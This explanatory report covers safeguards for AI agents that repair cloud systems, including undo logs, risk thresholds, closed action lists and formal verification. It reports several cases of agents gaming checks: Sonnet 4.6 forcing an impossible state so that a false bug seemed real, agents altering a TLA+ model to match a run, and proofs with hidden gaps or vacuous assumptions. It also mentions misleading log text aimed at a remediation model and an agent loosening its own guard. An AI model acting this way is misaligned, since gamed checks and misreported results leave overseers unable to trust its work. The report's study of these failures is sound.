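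Stratus keeps a list of its commands and the state each one replaced, so it can undo a repair by working through the list backwards. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy because its controllers bring the system back to whatever desired state Stratus restores. Stratus rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

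With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Stratus solved nine of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo failed repairs and retry. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs seem to have left the system in a state where later attempts rarely worked, so undoing them made the agent more capable as well as safer. The advantage may be smaller with better models, since Stratus repaired no more faults overall than Claude Code in the later SREGym tests.

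The proof covers only the moments between repairs, so severity can rise during one. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before Stratus brings it back to 15. Other agents never act on these intermediate states, but users experience them. The guarantee also depends on how well the severity score reflects actual harm. A repair that cleared an alert while corrupting customers' orders would lower the score, and Stratus would keep it.

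### Deciding whether to act at all

An agent that must always choose a repair will sometimes choose a bad one because it has no better option. To avoid this, the system in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) can also call a person, wait for more evidence, or deliberately do nothing.

For each possible repair, the system estimates three risks between 0 and 1:

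- The *blast radius* is the share of services that the repair might disturb.
- *Irreversibility* is the chance that a rollback would fail.
- *Uncertainty* is the amount of disagreement among five models that predict the outcome.

Each risk has its own threshold, and exceeding any one rules the repair out. A single combined score could hide differences in risk between repairs. For example, restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and is hard to reverse, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and is easy to reverse.

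In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. The runbook prescribed a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The system estimated the restart's irreversibility at 0.59, above the threshold of 0.55 for that situation, and rejected it. It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

Dai and colleagues trained and tested the system on 1,664 faults injected into a demonstration train-booking application with 41 services. Its repairs failed or made matters worse in 11.2% of cases, compared with 18.3% for a fixed runbook and 21.4% for a language model without a guard. It called a person in 36.5% of cases, while the other two never did.

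These percentages appear to be shares of all decisions. If so, the system acted in at most 63.5% of cases and acted wrongly in 11.2%, so about 18% of its actions failed, roughly the same as for the runbook. Much of the improvement would then come from handing cases to a person. The system seems to choose those cases well. Four other methods, adjusted to call a person equally often (about 34% of the time), had error rates of 13.8% to 14.8%, compared with 11.4% for this one.

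Operators can set the error rate they are willing to accept, but the system doesn't reliably stay within it. With a limit of 10%, the error rate was 11.2%, and with a limit of 5%, it was 7.8%. A fixed rule compares the system's numbers with the thresholds, but those numbers are predictions learned from past incidents. Dai and colleagues say the method offers no formal guarantee.

The system also hands cases to engineers less often when they are busy. As the engineers' load rose from 0.5 to 0.8 on the researchers' scale, the share of cases handed over fell from 27.8% to 2.8%. This spares busy engineers some interruptions, but in a large outage, when they are busiest and mistakes do the most damage, it would leave nearly every decision to the system.

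### Choosing from a closed list

The simplest way to limit an agent is to let it choose only from a short list. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies this to security incidents. The model can only name one of six intents, such as blocking a network address, stopping a program or disabling a user's account, and supply the target; it can't write commands.

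A conventional program then checks that the intent is on the list and that the target has the right form. For example, if the intent is to block an address, the target must be a valid address. The program inserts the target into a command that engineers wrote in advance and scans the result for forbidden programs and dangerous characters.

This design also limits the harm from misleading text an attacker places in a log. Even a completely deceived model can only pick an intent and a target. It could do damage by blocking a legitimate address, but it couldn't invent a new command.

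In a live test with 54 staged alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. The researchers required manual approval throughout, so none of them ran:

- In 36 cases, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address.
- In one case, it correctly proposed stopping a program but named an invalid target, which the validator would have rejected.
- In four cases, it proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled a stolen account. Every one of these was a permitted action with a valid target.

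Koutidis and colleagues count the last four as contained because the model issued only commands on the list. But an attacker with a stolen password could have returned from another address. The list guaranteed only that the commands had an approved form, so they could still fail to deal with the attack.

The list also consists mainly of containment actions, so rolling back a configuration would require a longer list or a person's approval. Yet it includes deleting a file, whereas Stratus would have moved the file to a backup disk.

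### What a guard lets through

A permitted action taken for the wrong reason is probably the hardest error for a guard to catch. For example, Claude mistook lost intermediate results for rising demand at Anthropic and called for more servers. Adding them might still have passed a guard's checks on the budget, the quota and the number of servers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for infrastructure changes that agents suggest. The gate can strictly enforce the procedure for admitting a change, but it can only judge probabilistically whether the change makes sense.

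Steps that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. Suppose a guard lets an agent remove up to 10% of the current servers at a time. Starting from 100, the agent can remove ten, then nine, then eight, and after seven permitted steps fewer than half the servers are left. A fixed minimum number of servers would prevent this, but engineers have to think of it beforehand.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a more general remedy in which an agent's whole plan is checked against written rules before the first step. If the plan fails, the agent gets a limited number of chances to correct it. If no version passes every check, the system runs the best partly verified plan. For production systems, stopping would be safer. Agents in an outage also have to change their plans as they learn more, and each new plan would need another check.

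A dry run can't predict every effect. For example, a dry run of a cache restart might correctly report that one program will restart and no settings will change, but it wouldn't show the surge of database requests while the cache is empty. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes testing each repair in a digital twin, a working copy of the system, and running it in production only if the estimated harm is small and a rollback is likely to succeed. A twin would reveal more than a dry run only if its traffic resembled that of real users, including their retries. The real system may also change between the test and the repair.

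Some actions can't be undone. An operator can put a drained cell back into service, but can't recall an email to a million customers or recover a deleted disk that has no backup. Even reversible actions have lasting effects, such as orders that customers abandoned. A guard can forbid irreversible actions or delay them, as Railway now does with deleted disks, but only if somebody has recognised that they are irreversible.

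An agent can also make errors after a change is approved. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes how an agent may repeat the change, carry out only part of it, or switch to a fallback mode with weaker rules. The service may look healthy throughout, so a guard that only checks for alerts afterwards would not catch the error.

### Whether a strict guard leaves the model anything to do

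Sceptics can object that a guard strict enough to be safe leaves the model nothing useful to do. If the permitted actions are all trivial, a script could perform them without the model. Some evidence supports this objection. When Dai and colleagues tightened the error limit to 5%, their system handed 48.2% of cases to people. In Takayama's test, AWS's agent couldn't carry out one of its own repairs because the operation wasn't on AWS's list of permitted actions.

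Even a short list of allowed actions can leave difficult choices. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a repair system for Kubernetes with only four kinds of action. A planner proposes one, and fixed checks enforce quotas, require approval where needed and cap the number of simultaneous repairs. In one test, the front page of a web shop or social network was slow because of another service behind it, so scaling up the front page would have been the wrong repair. A planner using Anthropic's Sonnet model picked the right service in every run, while Kubernetes' standard autoscaler never did.

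This shows that four actions are enough for useful repairs. It does not show that a language model is needed to choose among them, because ARBITER's rule-based planner also found the right service every time. The tests used only a few injected faults on a four-machine cluster. Evidence for most designs of this kind is similarly limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, finds that support for practices such as Stratus's rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

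The results for Stratus are a better answer to the objection that guards limit an agent. Guards that only block actions do, but Stratus's guard could undo mistakes, which let the agent try repairs that would otherwise have been too risky. It solved three times as many problems with undo as without, so a guard that can reverse mistakes may give an agent more freedom.

A guard's strictness can also depend on how severe the outage is. Walcer and colleagues argue that the risk of a mitigation should match the severity of the outage. They draw this lesson from a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, when a risky attempt to shed load set off a cascading failure. A guard might forbid a drain that pushes the other cells to 90% when only a few users see errors, but allow it when half of all users do. Engineers should set both limits in advance, because an agent that could declare an emergency could loosen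 its own guard.

How much a guard leaves to the model depends mostly on whether checking an action for harm is easier than finding a remedy. In Sha's example, checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it quickly. Similarly, finding a faulty cell to drain may mean searching thousands of log lines, while calculating the load that draining it would put on the other nine cells takes one division. But when an agent proposes restarting a cluster from a minority of its machines, the guard can't tell a dead machine from an unreachable one any better than the agent can, so it can only refuse or ask a person.

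## Formal verification, and models that write the automation beforehand

A guard is a program, so it can contain the same kind of timing error as the automation it checks. A guard that lets three agents drain three cells at once would pass any test that sent it one request at a time. Engineers can look for such errors by describing a system mathematically and having a computer examine every case. They have verified consensus protocols and Kubernetes controllers this way, but nobody can yet do the same for a language model's choice of repair. A language model can, however, help write the program, the mathematical description or the proof before anything runs.

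### Specifications, invariants and proofs

A formal specification usually describes the states a system can be in and the steps between them, and lists the properties the system must have. An invariant is a property that must be true in every state the system can reach, such as the rule that a Raft term never has two leaders.

A model checker is a program that starts from the initial state, takes every permitted step in every possible order and tests the invariants each time. If one fails, it prints the sequence of steps that led to the failure. Many engineers write their specifications for it in TLA+, a language developed by Leslie Lamport. The number of states grows so quickly with the number of machines and messages that engineers normally have to limit the check to a few of each.

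A machine-checked proof can cover a system with any number of machines. A person or program writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. Writing such a proof normally takes far more work than running a model checker.

### Two workers and one DNS record

The race that emptied DynamoDB's DNS record in October 2025 is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the record points to plan 1. Worker A has picked up plan 2, and worker B has picked up the newer plan 4. Each worker takes three steps:

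1. Check that its own plan is newer than the active one, and stop if it isn't.
2. Point the record to its own plan.
3. Delete every plan at least two numbers older than its own.

The invariant is that the record never points to a deleted plan. Two workers with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways (6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20). If one worker finishes before the other starts, nothing goes wrong. But the following order empties the record:

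| Step | Action | Active plan | Deleted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | none |
| 1 | A checks that plan 2 is newer than plan 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | B checks that plan 4 is newer than plan 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | B points the record to plan 4 | 4 | none |
| 4 | A points the record to plan 2 | 2 | none |
| 5 | B deletes plans 1 and 2 | 2, now deleted | 1 and 2 |

Six of the 20 orders break the invariant. In all six, B changes the record after A has checked it and before A writes to it.

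An obvious fix is to make the clean-up skip the active plan. This works in four of the six orders. In the other two, B deletes plans 1 and 2 while plan 4 is active, and A then points the record to plan 2, which no longer exists. An engineer who had studied only the original outage could easily miss these two cases.

Joining the check and the write into one indivisible step fixes the problem, because A can then write plan 2 only if the active plan is still older at that moment. With this change, none of the 20 orders breaks the invariant. As a side effect, operators can no longer undo a bad plan by pointing the record back to an older one. They would have to reissue the old plan under a new number.

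Checking 20 orders doesn't extend to a hundred workers, but a short proof covers any number of workers and plans. The proof uses a stronger claim, that every deleted plan has a lower number than the active one. This is true at the start because no plan has been deleted. A write can only raise the active number. A worker cleans up only after writing its own plan, plan *p*, so the active number is by then at least *p*. The clean-up deletes only plans numbered *p* − 2 or lower. No step can make the claim false, so it is always true.

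In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) built a fuller version from AWS's public summary, with a planner and two Enactors. The model checker, Spin, stored 23,201 states and found an order of steps in which the clean-up deleted the active plan. Making the critical steps indivisible removed the error.

*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes how the blog's author used ChatGPT to translate Younas's work into TLA+. The translation treated everything an Enactor does as a single step, so no race could occur in the model. The author found the race only after splitting that step into three. A less experienced engineer might have stopped at the first version, which showed no race even though the system could fail.

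### What AWS found in its own code

AWS has since modelled the race itself. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* is a machine-generated transcript of a talk by Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer. Howard said AWS had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB but none of the DNS automation. After the outage, the team wrote one in TLA+ with help from Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, starting from old design documents and code comments.

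The model checker found no error in the original design. Over the years, the code had departed from that design in small details that made the race possible. *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that a formal model written at design time would not have caught the race, because the race did not exist yet.

The team then gave Amazon Q the TLA+ model and the code running on the day, and asked where they differed. Some of the differences it found were deliberate simplifications in the model, such as a fixed list of plans where the real system keeps producing new ones. Others had led to the race, and the engineers had to tell the two kinds apart. They had a fix by 22 October, repeated the comparison to check it, and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October.

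Howard called comparing the formal model with the code "game changing", since customers use the code and not the design. The comparison is weaker evidence than the model checker's result, though, because Amazon Q may overlook a difference without anyone noticing, while the checker covers every order of steps in the formal model.

### Verification in industry

Amazon's engineers have used TLA+ since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe and colleagues, 2015). *TLA+ at AWS* reports more than 100 TLA+ models written inside the company. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025) that many engineers found the language hard to learn because it resembles mathematics more than programming. AWS therefore also develops P, in which engineers describe a system as a set of programs that exchange messages.

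Amazon's storage service S3 could once return the old version of a file for a short time after a customer saved a new one. The S3 team used the modeling language P to check the new protocol that fixed this, and found several design errors before writing the final code. Checking a design can also make a system faster. Formal models of a database protocol helped engineers reduce the time needed to commit a change, from two network round trips to one and a half, without giving up any safety property.

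AWS built PObserve in 2023 to help keep code consistent with its specification. The tool checks logs from a running system against the specification. It can only find errors that occur in a recorded run, but it examines the real system rather than a description of it.

AWS reserves full proofs for a few critical components. One is Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what, which is close to what a guard does. The team proved security properties of one version of Cedar, then used many inputs to test the faster version that customers run against the proved one.

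Brooker and Desai both work at AWS and do not estimate how many outages these methods have prevented. They acknowledge a gap for metastable failures, which don't fit neatly into safety or liveness, so AWS studies them mainly by simulation.

Anvil (Sun et al., 2024) applies machine-checked proof to Kubernetes controllers. The main property is liveness, meaning that if the desired state stops changing, the controller eventually brings the cluster to that state and keeps it there. For the web server with five copies, the controller eventually has all five running, regardless of when crashes and delays occur, and doesn't then start deleting them. Testing can't establish this, because the controller might go wrong after the test ends.

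The proof assumes that crashes and failed requests eventually stop, and that Kubernetes itself behaves as the specification describes. That specification is long, averaging 2,037 lines per task across the 63 proof tasks that *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) extracted from Anvil's controllers. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a task from a verified Kubernetes controller, in a file of 4,179 lines, where the prover has to show that once none of the objects in progress is marked for deletion, this remains true permanently.

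Before language models could help, formal verification was slow. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel et al., 2026) lists Anvil among the verified systems that took experts months or years. Few operators would spend that long on a controller they expect to rewrite next year.

### Errors in Raft's specification

Raft had a formal specification in TLA+ from the start, and its designers used that specification in a handwritten proof that the protocol is safe. Evrard (2020), in *Modeling the Raft Distributed Consensus Protocol in LNT*, reports finding two errors in the specification while rewriting it in another formal language. The maintainers have corrected both, and Bora, Pham and Willemse (2024), in *Modelling the Raft Distributed Consensus Protocol in mCRL2*, describe them as minor. Still, specialists had written and studied the specification with unusual care, and the errors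 were found only when someone rewrote it independently.

Bora and colleagues' own work shows how narrow a check can be. Their basic case has three machines, two client commands, one term, room for three messages in the network, and no crashes, yet it already has more than 200,000 states. Its network may reorder messages but never loses or duplicates them, although the real protocol must tolerate both. They say adding message loss would be easy, but it would multiply the number of states again.

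### Why a live decision is different

To verify a program, engineers need a short statement of what it should do, such as "the record never points to a deleted plan". Nobody has such a statement for an agent's choice of repair. If engineers could define the right repair for every possible outage, they could write it as a rule instead of using an agent.

Engineers can verify a guard around the agent without modeling the agent's reasoning. They replace that reasoning with a process that may request any action at any moment, and the model checker tries every request in every order, including foolish and malicious ones. If an invariant such as the limit of one drained cell holds in every case, it holds for today's agent and any later version, as long as the agent can reach production only through the guard. The checker would also catch a guard that reads and raises its count of drained cells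 in separate steps.

This result covers safety only, and an agent that does nothing useful satisfies the invariant perfectly.

### Moving the model to design time

Operators can also use a language model earlier, to write a rule or controller that people inspect before it goes into service. The model then has hours instead of minutes to work, and reviewers can reject a faulty draft before it causes an outage. Once deployed, the rule or controller runs quickly and keeps working if the service that runs the model is down. If it is deterministic, it also produces the same answer on every machine in a consensus group.

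A rule written beforehand covers only situations somebody foresaw, while an agent working during an outage can respond to a combination of faults that no rule mentions. A rule written by a model can also be wrong, and it may reach every machine at once, so it needs a canary release like any other change.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example of this approach. Language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test runs and scores each version (*Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge*, 2026). In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a short rule for Borg, the software that decides which of Google's machines runs which job. A machine can have free memory but no free processor time, which leaves the memory useless. The new rule places jobs so that this happens less often, and Google said the rule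 recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide.

Google's engineers preferred the rule to a neural network partly because they could read it. They had no proof that it was the best rule, or even a good one, for future workloads, because its score came from simulations of past ones. That seems acceptable for this job, since a poor placement wastes capacity but doesn't corrupt data.

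A consensus protocol needs stronger evidence. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* presents a program that searches for new protocols and accepts one only after a model checker has checked every possible execution for a fixed number of machines, including executions with crashes and lost messages. The researchers also asked GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro for a consensus protocol, and both answered correctly on the first attempt with FloodSet, a known algorithm. This ability is useful because an operator usually needs a reliable old protocol more than a new one, but the result is little evidence of how the models would handle a problem without a published solution.

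### Language models that write specifications

In 2025, language models could write specifications for small programs but not for large ones. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave four language models the source code of real systems and asked for a TLA+ specification of each system. Automatic tests checked each specification's syntax, whether it ran, whether it matched the behaviour of the real code and whether it satisfied known invariants.

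For a spinlock, a simple device that lets one program at a time use a resource, most scores were perfect or close to it. For etcd's Raft code, about 2,000 lines, three of the four language models produced TLA+ with invalid grammar when they worked directly from the code. Claude Sonnet 4 got further, but its version matched only 7.69% of the code's actions. Across the benchmark, the generated TLA+ models violated 41.9% of liveness properties, which describe what must eventually happen, but only 8.3% of safety properties.

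Progress since then has come from the tools around the language model as well as the model itself. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents read a program, infer its invariants and write a TLA+ model. The system then records what the real program does and checks that the TLA+ model allows it. It also uses a model checker to find out whether the TLA+ model allows behavior that should be impossible.

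An agent's TLA+ model must be tested both against recorded runs and with a model checker, because agents take shortcuts. In Kudu, a database that uses Raft, an agent's model failed to reproduce a recorded run. The agent fixed the mismatch by letting a follower overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model then matched the run, but it also allowed a delayed message to erase a committed entry, which the model checker caught.

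When the checker finds a violation, Specula tries to reproduce it in the real program. The researchers applied it to 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reported 89 to the developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One bug is in HashiCorp's Raft library, where a leader with a stalled disk keeps sending heartbeats. The other machines therefore never elect a replacement, and the cluster cannot commit anything. etcd's developers want an election in this situation. Specula also found two bugs in etcd's Raft library, one of them new, though the developers had not confirmed the new one.

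The researchers compared Specula with an ordinary coding agent on five systems:

| Method | Quality of the TLA+ model | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Specula, Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools, Claude Opus 4.8 | 82% | 3 |
| Claude Code alone, Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 2 |
| Specula, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 10 |
| Specula, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 0 |

The quality score uses SysMoBench's tests, which several of the same researchers designed, writing the invariants by hand. The score is a poor guide to usefulness, since Specula scored 93% with Sonnet 4.6 but found only a sixth of the bugs it found with Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 also cheated in six cases by forcing an impossible state into the running program, against its instructions, so that a false bug seemed real.

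A full check took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57. At that price, an operator could repeat it with every major release and catch the kind of drift that AWS discovered only after its outage. But finding many bugs doesn't show that none are left, and the researchers say that Specula offers no formal guarantee. An agent may leave out the behaviour that matters, and 99.1% of the invariants it wrote concern safety, so it is more likely to miss a system that gets stuck.

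These results also depend on a strong agent with good tools. *TLA-Prover* (2026) reports that untuned language models produce a specification the model checker accepts in fewer than one attempt in ten. Acceptance can also mean little, because a specification that permits everything will never fail. The paper therefore recommends deliberately introducing errors to see whether the check detects them.

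### Language models that write proofs

Proofs suit language models better in one respect, because a proof assistant rejects a faulty argument however convincing it sounds. VeruSAGE-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, contains 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems, including an operating system and Anvil's controllers. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, completed 17% of them with an ordinary coding agent. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, completed 94%.

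For about half the tasks, human experts had already broken the proof into smaller statements, called lemmas, which the language model could use without proving them. When the researchers removed the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell from 92% to 87%. On Anvil's controllers it fell to 41%, at an average cost of $96 per task. For these controllers, the hard part is often finding a stronger claim that no step can break, like the one about deleted plans, but for a whole cluster.

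By May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues' system had solved 838 of the 849 tasks with the lemmas in place. They also gave it the harder problem of writing both the code and the proof for a database spread over several machines. The specifications stated what users can rely on, such as always seeing their own latest changes. Earlier coding agents, which typically wrote the whole program before trying to prove it correct, succeeded on two of seven specifications. The new system writes a little code and the matching piece of proof at a time, so the proof assistant can reject a bad design early. It succeeded on all seven, in an average of 6.9 hours and for $106 each.

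These programs were at least as fast as the experts' versions in most cases, so verification didn't have to make them slow. However, people wrote the specifications, and an expert needed a few days to write six of them.

The Rocq proof assistant can accept a file that isn't a finished proof. An author can mark a statement as "admitted" and prove it later, or add an assumption that makes the result trivial. Agarwal and colleagues run a fixed script that looks for such gaps. With the script, 20 of 21 runs ended in a genuine proof, and the other did not finish. Without it, only seven proofs were genuine. Nine left gaps or relied on added assumptions, and five were vacuous, meaning they proved nothing of interest, just as "every message arrives in order" is true of a program that never sends a message.

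Later results cover harder and larger systems. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that a coding agent had proved all 217 lemmas in a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries, including the parts that let several threads share data. In September, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reported that many copies of Claude Code, working in parallel, had verified the kernel of xv6, a small operating system. The project contains 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

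Nobody can read all of that, but most of it doesn't need to be read. The agents wrote a specification for each function in the kernel. If two specifications don't fit together, the proof of the main theorem fails, which usually exposes a mistake in one of them. The tools also list every assumption the theorem depends on. People still have to judge whether the theorem and the assumptions are the right ones.

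### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a distributed system depends on assumptions about clocks, networks and operators. Suppose a proof shows that two machines never hold the same ten-second lease at once, provided their clocks run at the same speed. If the leader's clock runs 10% slow, the leader keeps the lease for about 11.1 seconds (10 ÷ 0.9), while the standby takes over after ten. There are then two leaders for about a second, even though the proof is correct, because the clocks don't meet its assumption.

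Operators can break an assumption of the proof without changing the code. Raft relies on each machine keeping a record of its vote. If an engineer, or an agent with broad permissions, restores a machine from an old backup, that record may be missing, and the machine may vote a second time in the same term. The verified program then runs exactly as written but can still help elect two leaders.

Another risk is that a language model that writes both the code and the specification can repeat the same misunderstanding in both. Suppose it wrongly assumes that AWS's Enactors never run at the same time. It writes a clean-up that checks and writes in separate steps, and a specification in which each Enactor does all its work in one step. The model checker finds no error, because the code and the specification agree. ChatGPT's translation made the same mistake in the specification, and the blog's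 author caught it only because AWS's summary had already described the race.

Asking a second language model to write the specification may help, but both models may misread the same design document. Taking the specification from a different source is safer. Agarwal and colleagues had a human expert write it. Specula derives it from the program and its history, but about 87% of its invariants cite the code or its comments as evidence, so an old mistake in the code could be treated as intended behaviour.

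MongoDB shows how hard it can be to tell a deliberate design change from a mistake. Raft requires a majority of machines to store an entry on disk before it counts as committed, but MongoDB can be set to count it while it is still only in memory, which is faster but less durable. Specula correctly concluded from the project's revision history that this was deliberate, and wrote a weaker invariant. But if a programmer had made the change by accident and described it confidently, an agent might well have reached the same conclusion.

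People therefore need to review the specification even if they leave the proof to machines. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), Claude wrote many of the later theorems and proofs, and Lean checked them all. The researchers still reviewed every change, because Lean can't check whether a theorem expresses what they meant. An operator's most important reviewer may be the engineer who knows how the system failed last time, and that engineer may never have read a formal specification.

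## Which decisions should stay deterministic

The case for keeping some decisions away from language models rests on three premises:

1. Some wrong actions spread faster than anyone can correct them.
2. For the decisions that lead to those actions, engineers can specify the right behaviour.
3. Nobody can yet show that a language model meets the specification.

Leader election in Raft is the clearest example of a decision that a model should not make. Two leaders can damage data within seconds, a short set of rules defines a valid election, and no test of a model covers every order in which messages may arrive.

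The argument applies only to decisions that are both dangerous and possible to specify. Choosing a repair in an unfamiliar outage can be just as dangerous, but nobody can specify the right repair. Keeping models out of that choice therefore requires a different reason, such as that a mistake would be irreversible.

### Objections to the premises

Fixed rules also cause outages that spread too fast to stop. Conventional software caused the control errors in the 2025 outages at AWS, Google Cloud and Cloudflare, and at Google a blank policy reached every region within seconds. An operator would have gained nothing by choosing rules like those over a model.

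Rules cause nearly all the outages because they still run nearly everything, so these outages don't show that rules fail more often than models would. But determinism alone isn't enough. Nobody had modelled the DynamoDB clean-up before it failed, and once AWS's engineers did, they could find the race and remove it. Palcuie, by contrast, has had to correct Claude's misreading of the same kind of graph six or seven times. The case for rules therefore applies only to those that somebody has verified, not to old scripts that nobody has checked. The outages don't make agents look less risky, either. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, who want agents to do more, warn that an agent's mistake can spread much further and faster than a human operator's.

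Another objection is that no specification lists every way a system can fail. Ordinary alerts have this weakness because engineers tend to add them after a failure has happened. Google therefore built Detectr, which uses a language model to find outages in support tickets, forums and social media posts. It discards irrelevant posts, groups similar complaints, drops groups that look like noise and writes a report for engineers. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Detectr was the main way Google's teams learned of many outages, and earlier detection has spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total.

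A specification can limit actions without listing every possible failure. Raft's limit of one leader per term applies whether a failure comes from a fire, a cut cable or something nobody has imagined. The objection that a specification can't anticipate every failure therefore applies to repairs, which depend on the cause, but not to prohibitions, which mostly don't. However, prohibitions can prolong outages, because machines that have lost their majority stay down until somebody intervenes, even when restarting them would have been harmless.

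Models' rapid progress in writing proofs suggests that the premise about what nobody can yet show may also become outdated. But Bilal and colleagues, who reviewed 185 sources on agents in operations, point out that a benchmark can show that a model performs a task without showing that it is safe to deploy.

A better language model adds nothing to decisions small enough to check completely. For example, an engineer could show that a model always recognises a majority among five machines by testing all 32 combinations of votes (2⁵), but a table of those 32 answers is a fixed rule that does the same job in microseconds. Better models matter much more for decisions where nobody can specify the answer, and for writing rules before they go into service.

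The most awkward objection is that people aren't deterministic either. Operators let engineers run dangerous commands without proof that they will choose the right ones, and Facebook's 2021 outage began with such a command. If an engineer may restart a minority of machines as a new cluster, it seems inconsistent to forbid a model with a better record from doing the same.

Keeping language models out of fully specified decisions is consistent with how we treat people, who don't make those decisions either. For example, software counts Raft votes. For other decisions, models should be compared with people, who have some advantages. An engineer usually works slowly enough for colleagues to notice a mistake, can phone the data centre to ask whether the missing machines have power, and rarely makes the same error in twenty places at once. Operators could give an agent some of these advantages,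 for example by limiting it to one action every ten minutes. Whether the agent or the engineer should decide then depends on how often each makes mistakes. The few direct comparisons, such as the test on live databases, favour people, but that can change with the next model.

### Ashby's law and the case for models

A theory from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, supports the opposing case. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) argued that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances it must handle. He called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of possibilities. For example, a thermostat that can only switch on the heating can't keep a room comfortable in a heatwave, however good its sensor.

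*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, gives the law as an inequality:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in whatever the controller is meant to keep constant. K is buffering, such as spare capacity, which absorbs disturbances without any response from the controller. Variety is a logarithm, so each subtraction corresponds to a division.

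Suppose a service can fail in 64 ways that each need different treatment, and a script has eight responses. Without buffering, the service can end up in at least eight conditions (64 ÷ 8), and the operator wants only one of them. If spare capacity halves the number of failures that need different treatment, at least four conditions remain. The operator can get down to one only by adding responses or buffering.

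Papapanagiotou and colleagues make a practical version of this argument, writing that Google's services have reached a complexity that "traditional, deterministic automation can no longer fully address". Now that models write the code, companies are aiming for up to four times as many code changes, which undermines even rollback, the most dependable fixed remedy. Suppose a release at noon is faulty, and thirty more changes go out before an alarm goes off, including one that closes a security hole. Rolling back to the morning's version would reopen the hole.

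Google calls this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". Its engineers want to switch off only the faulty feature, or have a model write a small correction and release that. Both options require some knowledge of what the thirty changes do, which isn't used by a rule that rolls back whenever errors rise after a release.

There is a strong case for letting a language model respond to unfamiliar outages. Systems change faster every year, and engineers usually write a rule only after they have seen the failure it covers, so the rules lag behind. A language model can read the thirty changes and compose a response that no engineer prepared. Without it, users wait while an engineer wakes up, logs in and works out what has happened. On this view, relying on fixed rules lets unfamiliar outages run longer, so it isn't the cautious option.

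This argument is persuasive for using a model to diagnose problems and propose repairs. It is less persuasive for letting a model act alone, because the law of requisite variety states only the minimum a controller needs. A model with a thousand available commands has plenty of variety, but it will still pick the wrong command if it misreads the graph.

The law also assumes that the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different results. In operations, one response often works for many faults. Kubernetes replaces a missing copy of a program whatever made it disappear, and a drain ends the harm from most faults confined to one site. *The Law of Requisite Variety* raises a similar difficulty with the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment, though it has only two actions, moving more randomly or less. Operators can do much the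 same by building in spare capacity and simple general remedies, but that costs money and won't help with every fault.

The controller in Ashby's sense is the whole arrangement of rules, models and people. If a model can propose a thousand repairs and a guard forbids fifty, the controller keeps most of its variety. But each prohibition carries a risk, because the forbidden repair may be the only one that works.

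Google's own plans are more conservative than its claim about automation suggests. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want deterministic limits under human control on everything an agent does in production. They also want agents to act alone first in routine incidents, such as a local shortage of capacity or a familiar temporary failure, so that engineers can concentrate on novel ones. Ashby's law would imply nearly the reverse, because routine incidents are the easiest to write rules for. Google's highest autonomy level includes incidents that no simple playbook covers, but AI Operator officially works below that level. Google therefore treats the claim that rules no longer *fully* suffice as a reason to add models to the rules rather than remove the rules.

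### Five questions about a decision

Both sides rely on a few properties of the decision itself, and an operator can check these in advance:

- *Can engineers specify the right answer?* If so, a verified rule can give it, and a model adds mostly risk.
- *Can anyone undo the action?* This includes its effects on users.
- *How fast must somebody act?* Within a second, neither a person nor a model is much use. Within a few minutes, an agent may be the only one ready to act. Within hours, a person has time to review a proposal.
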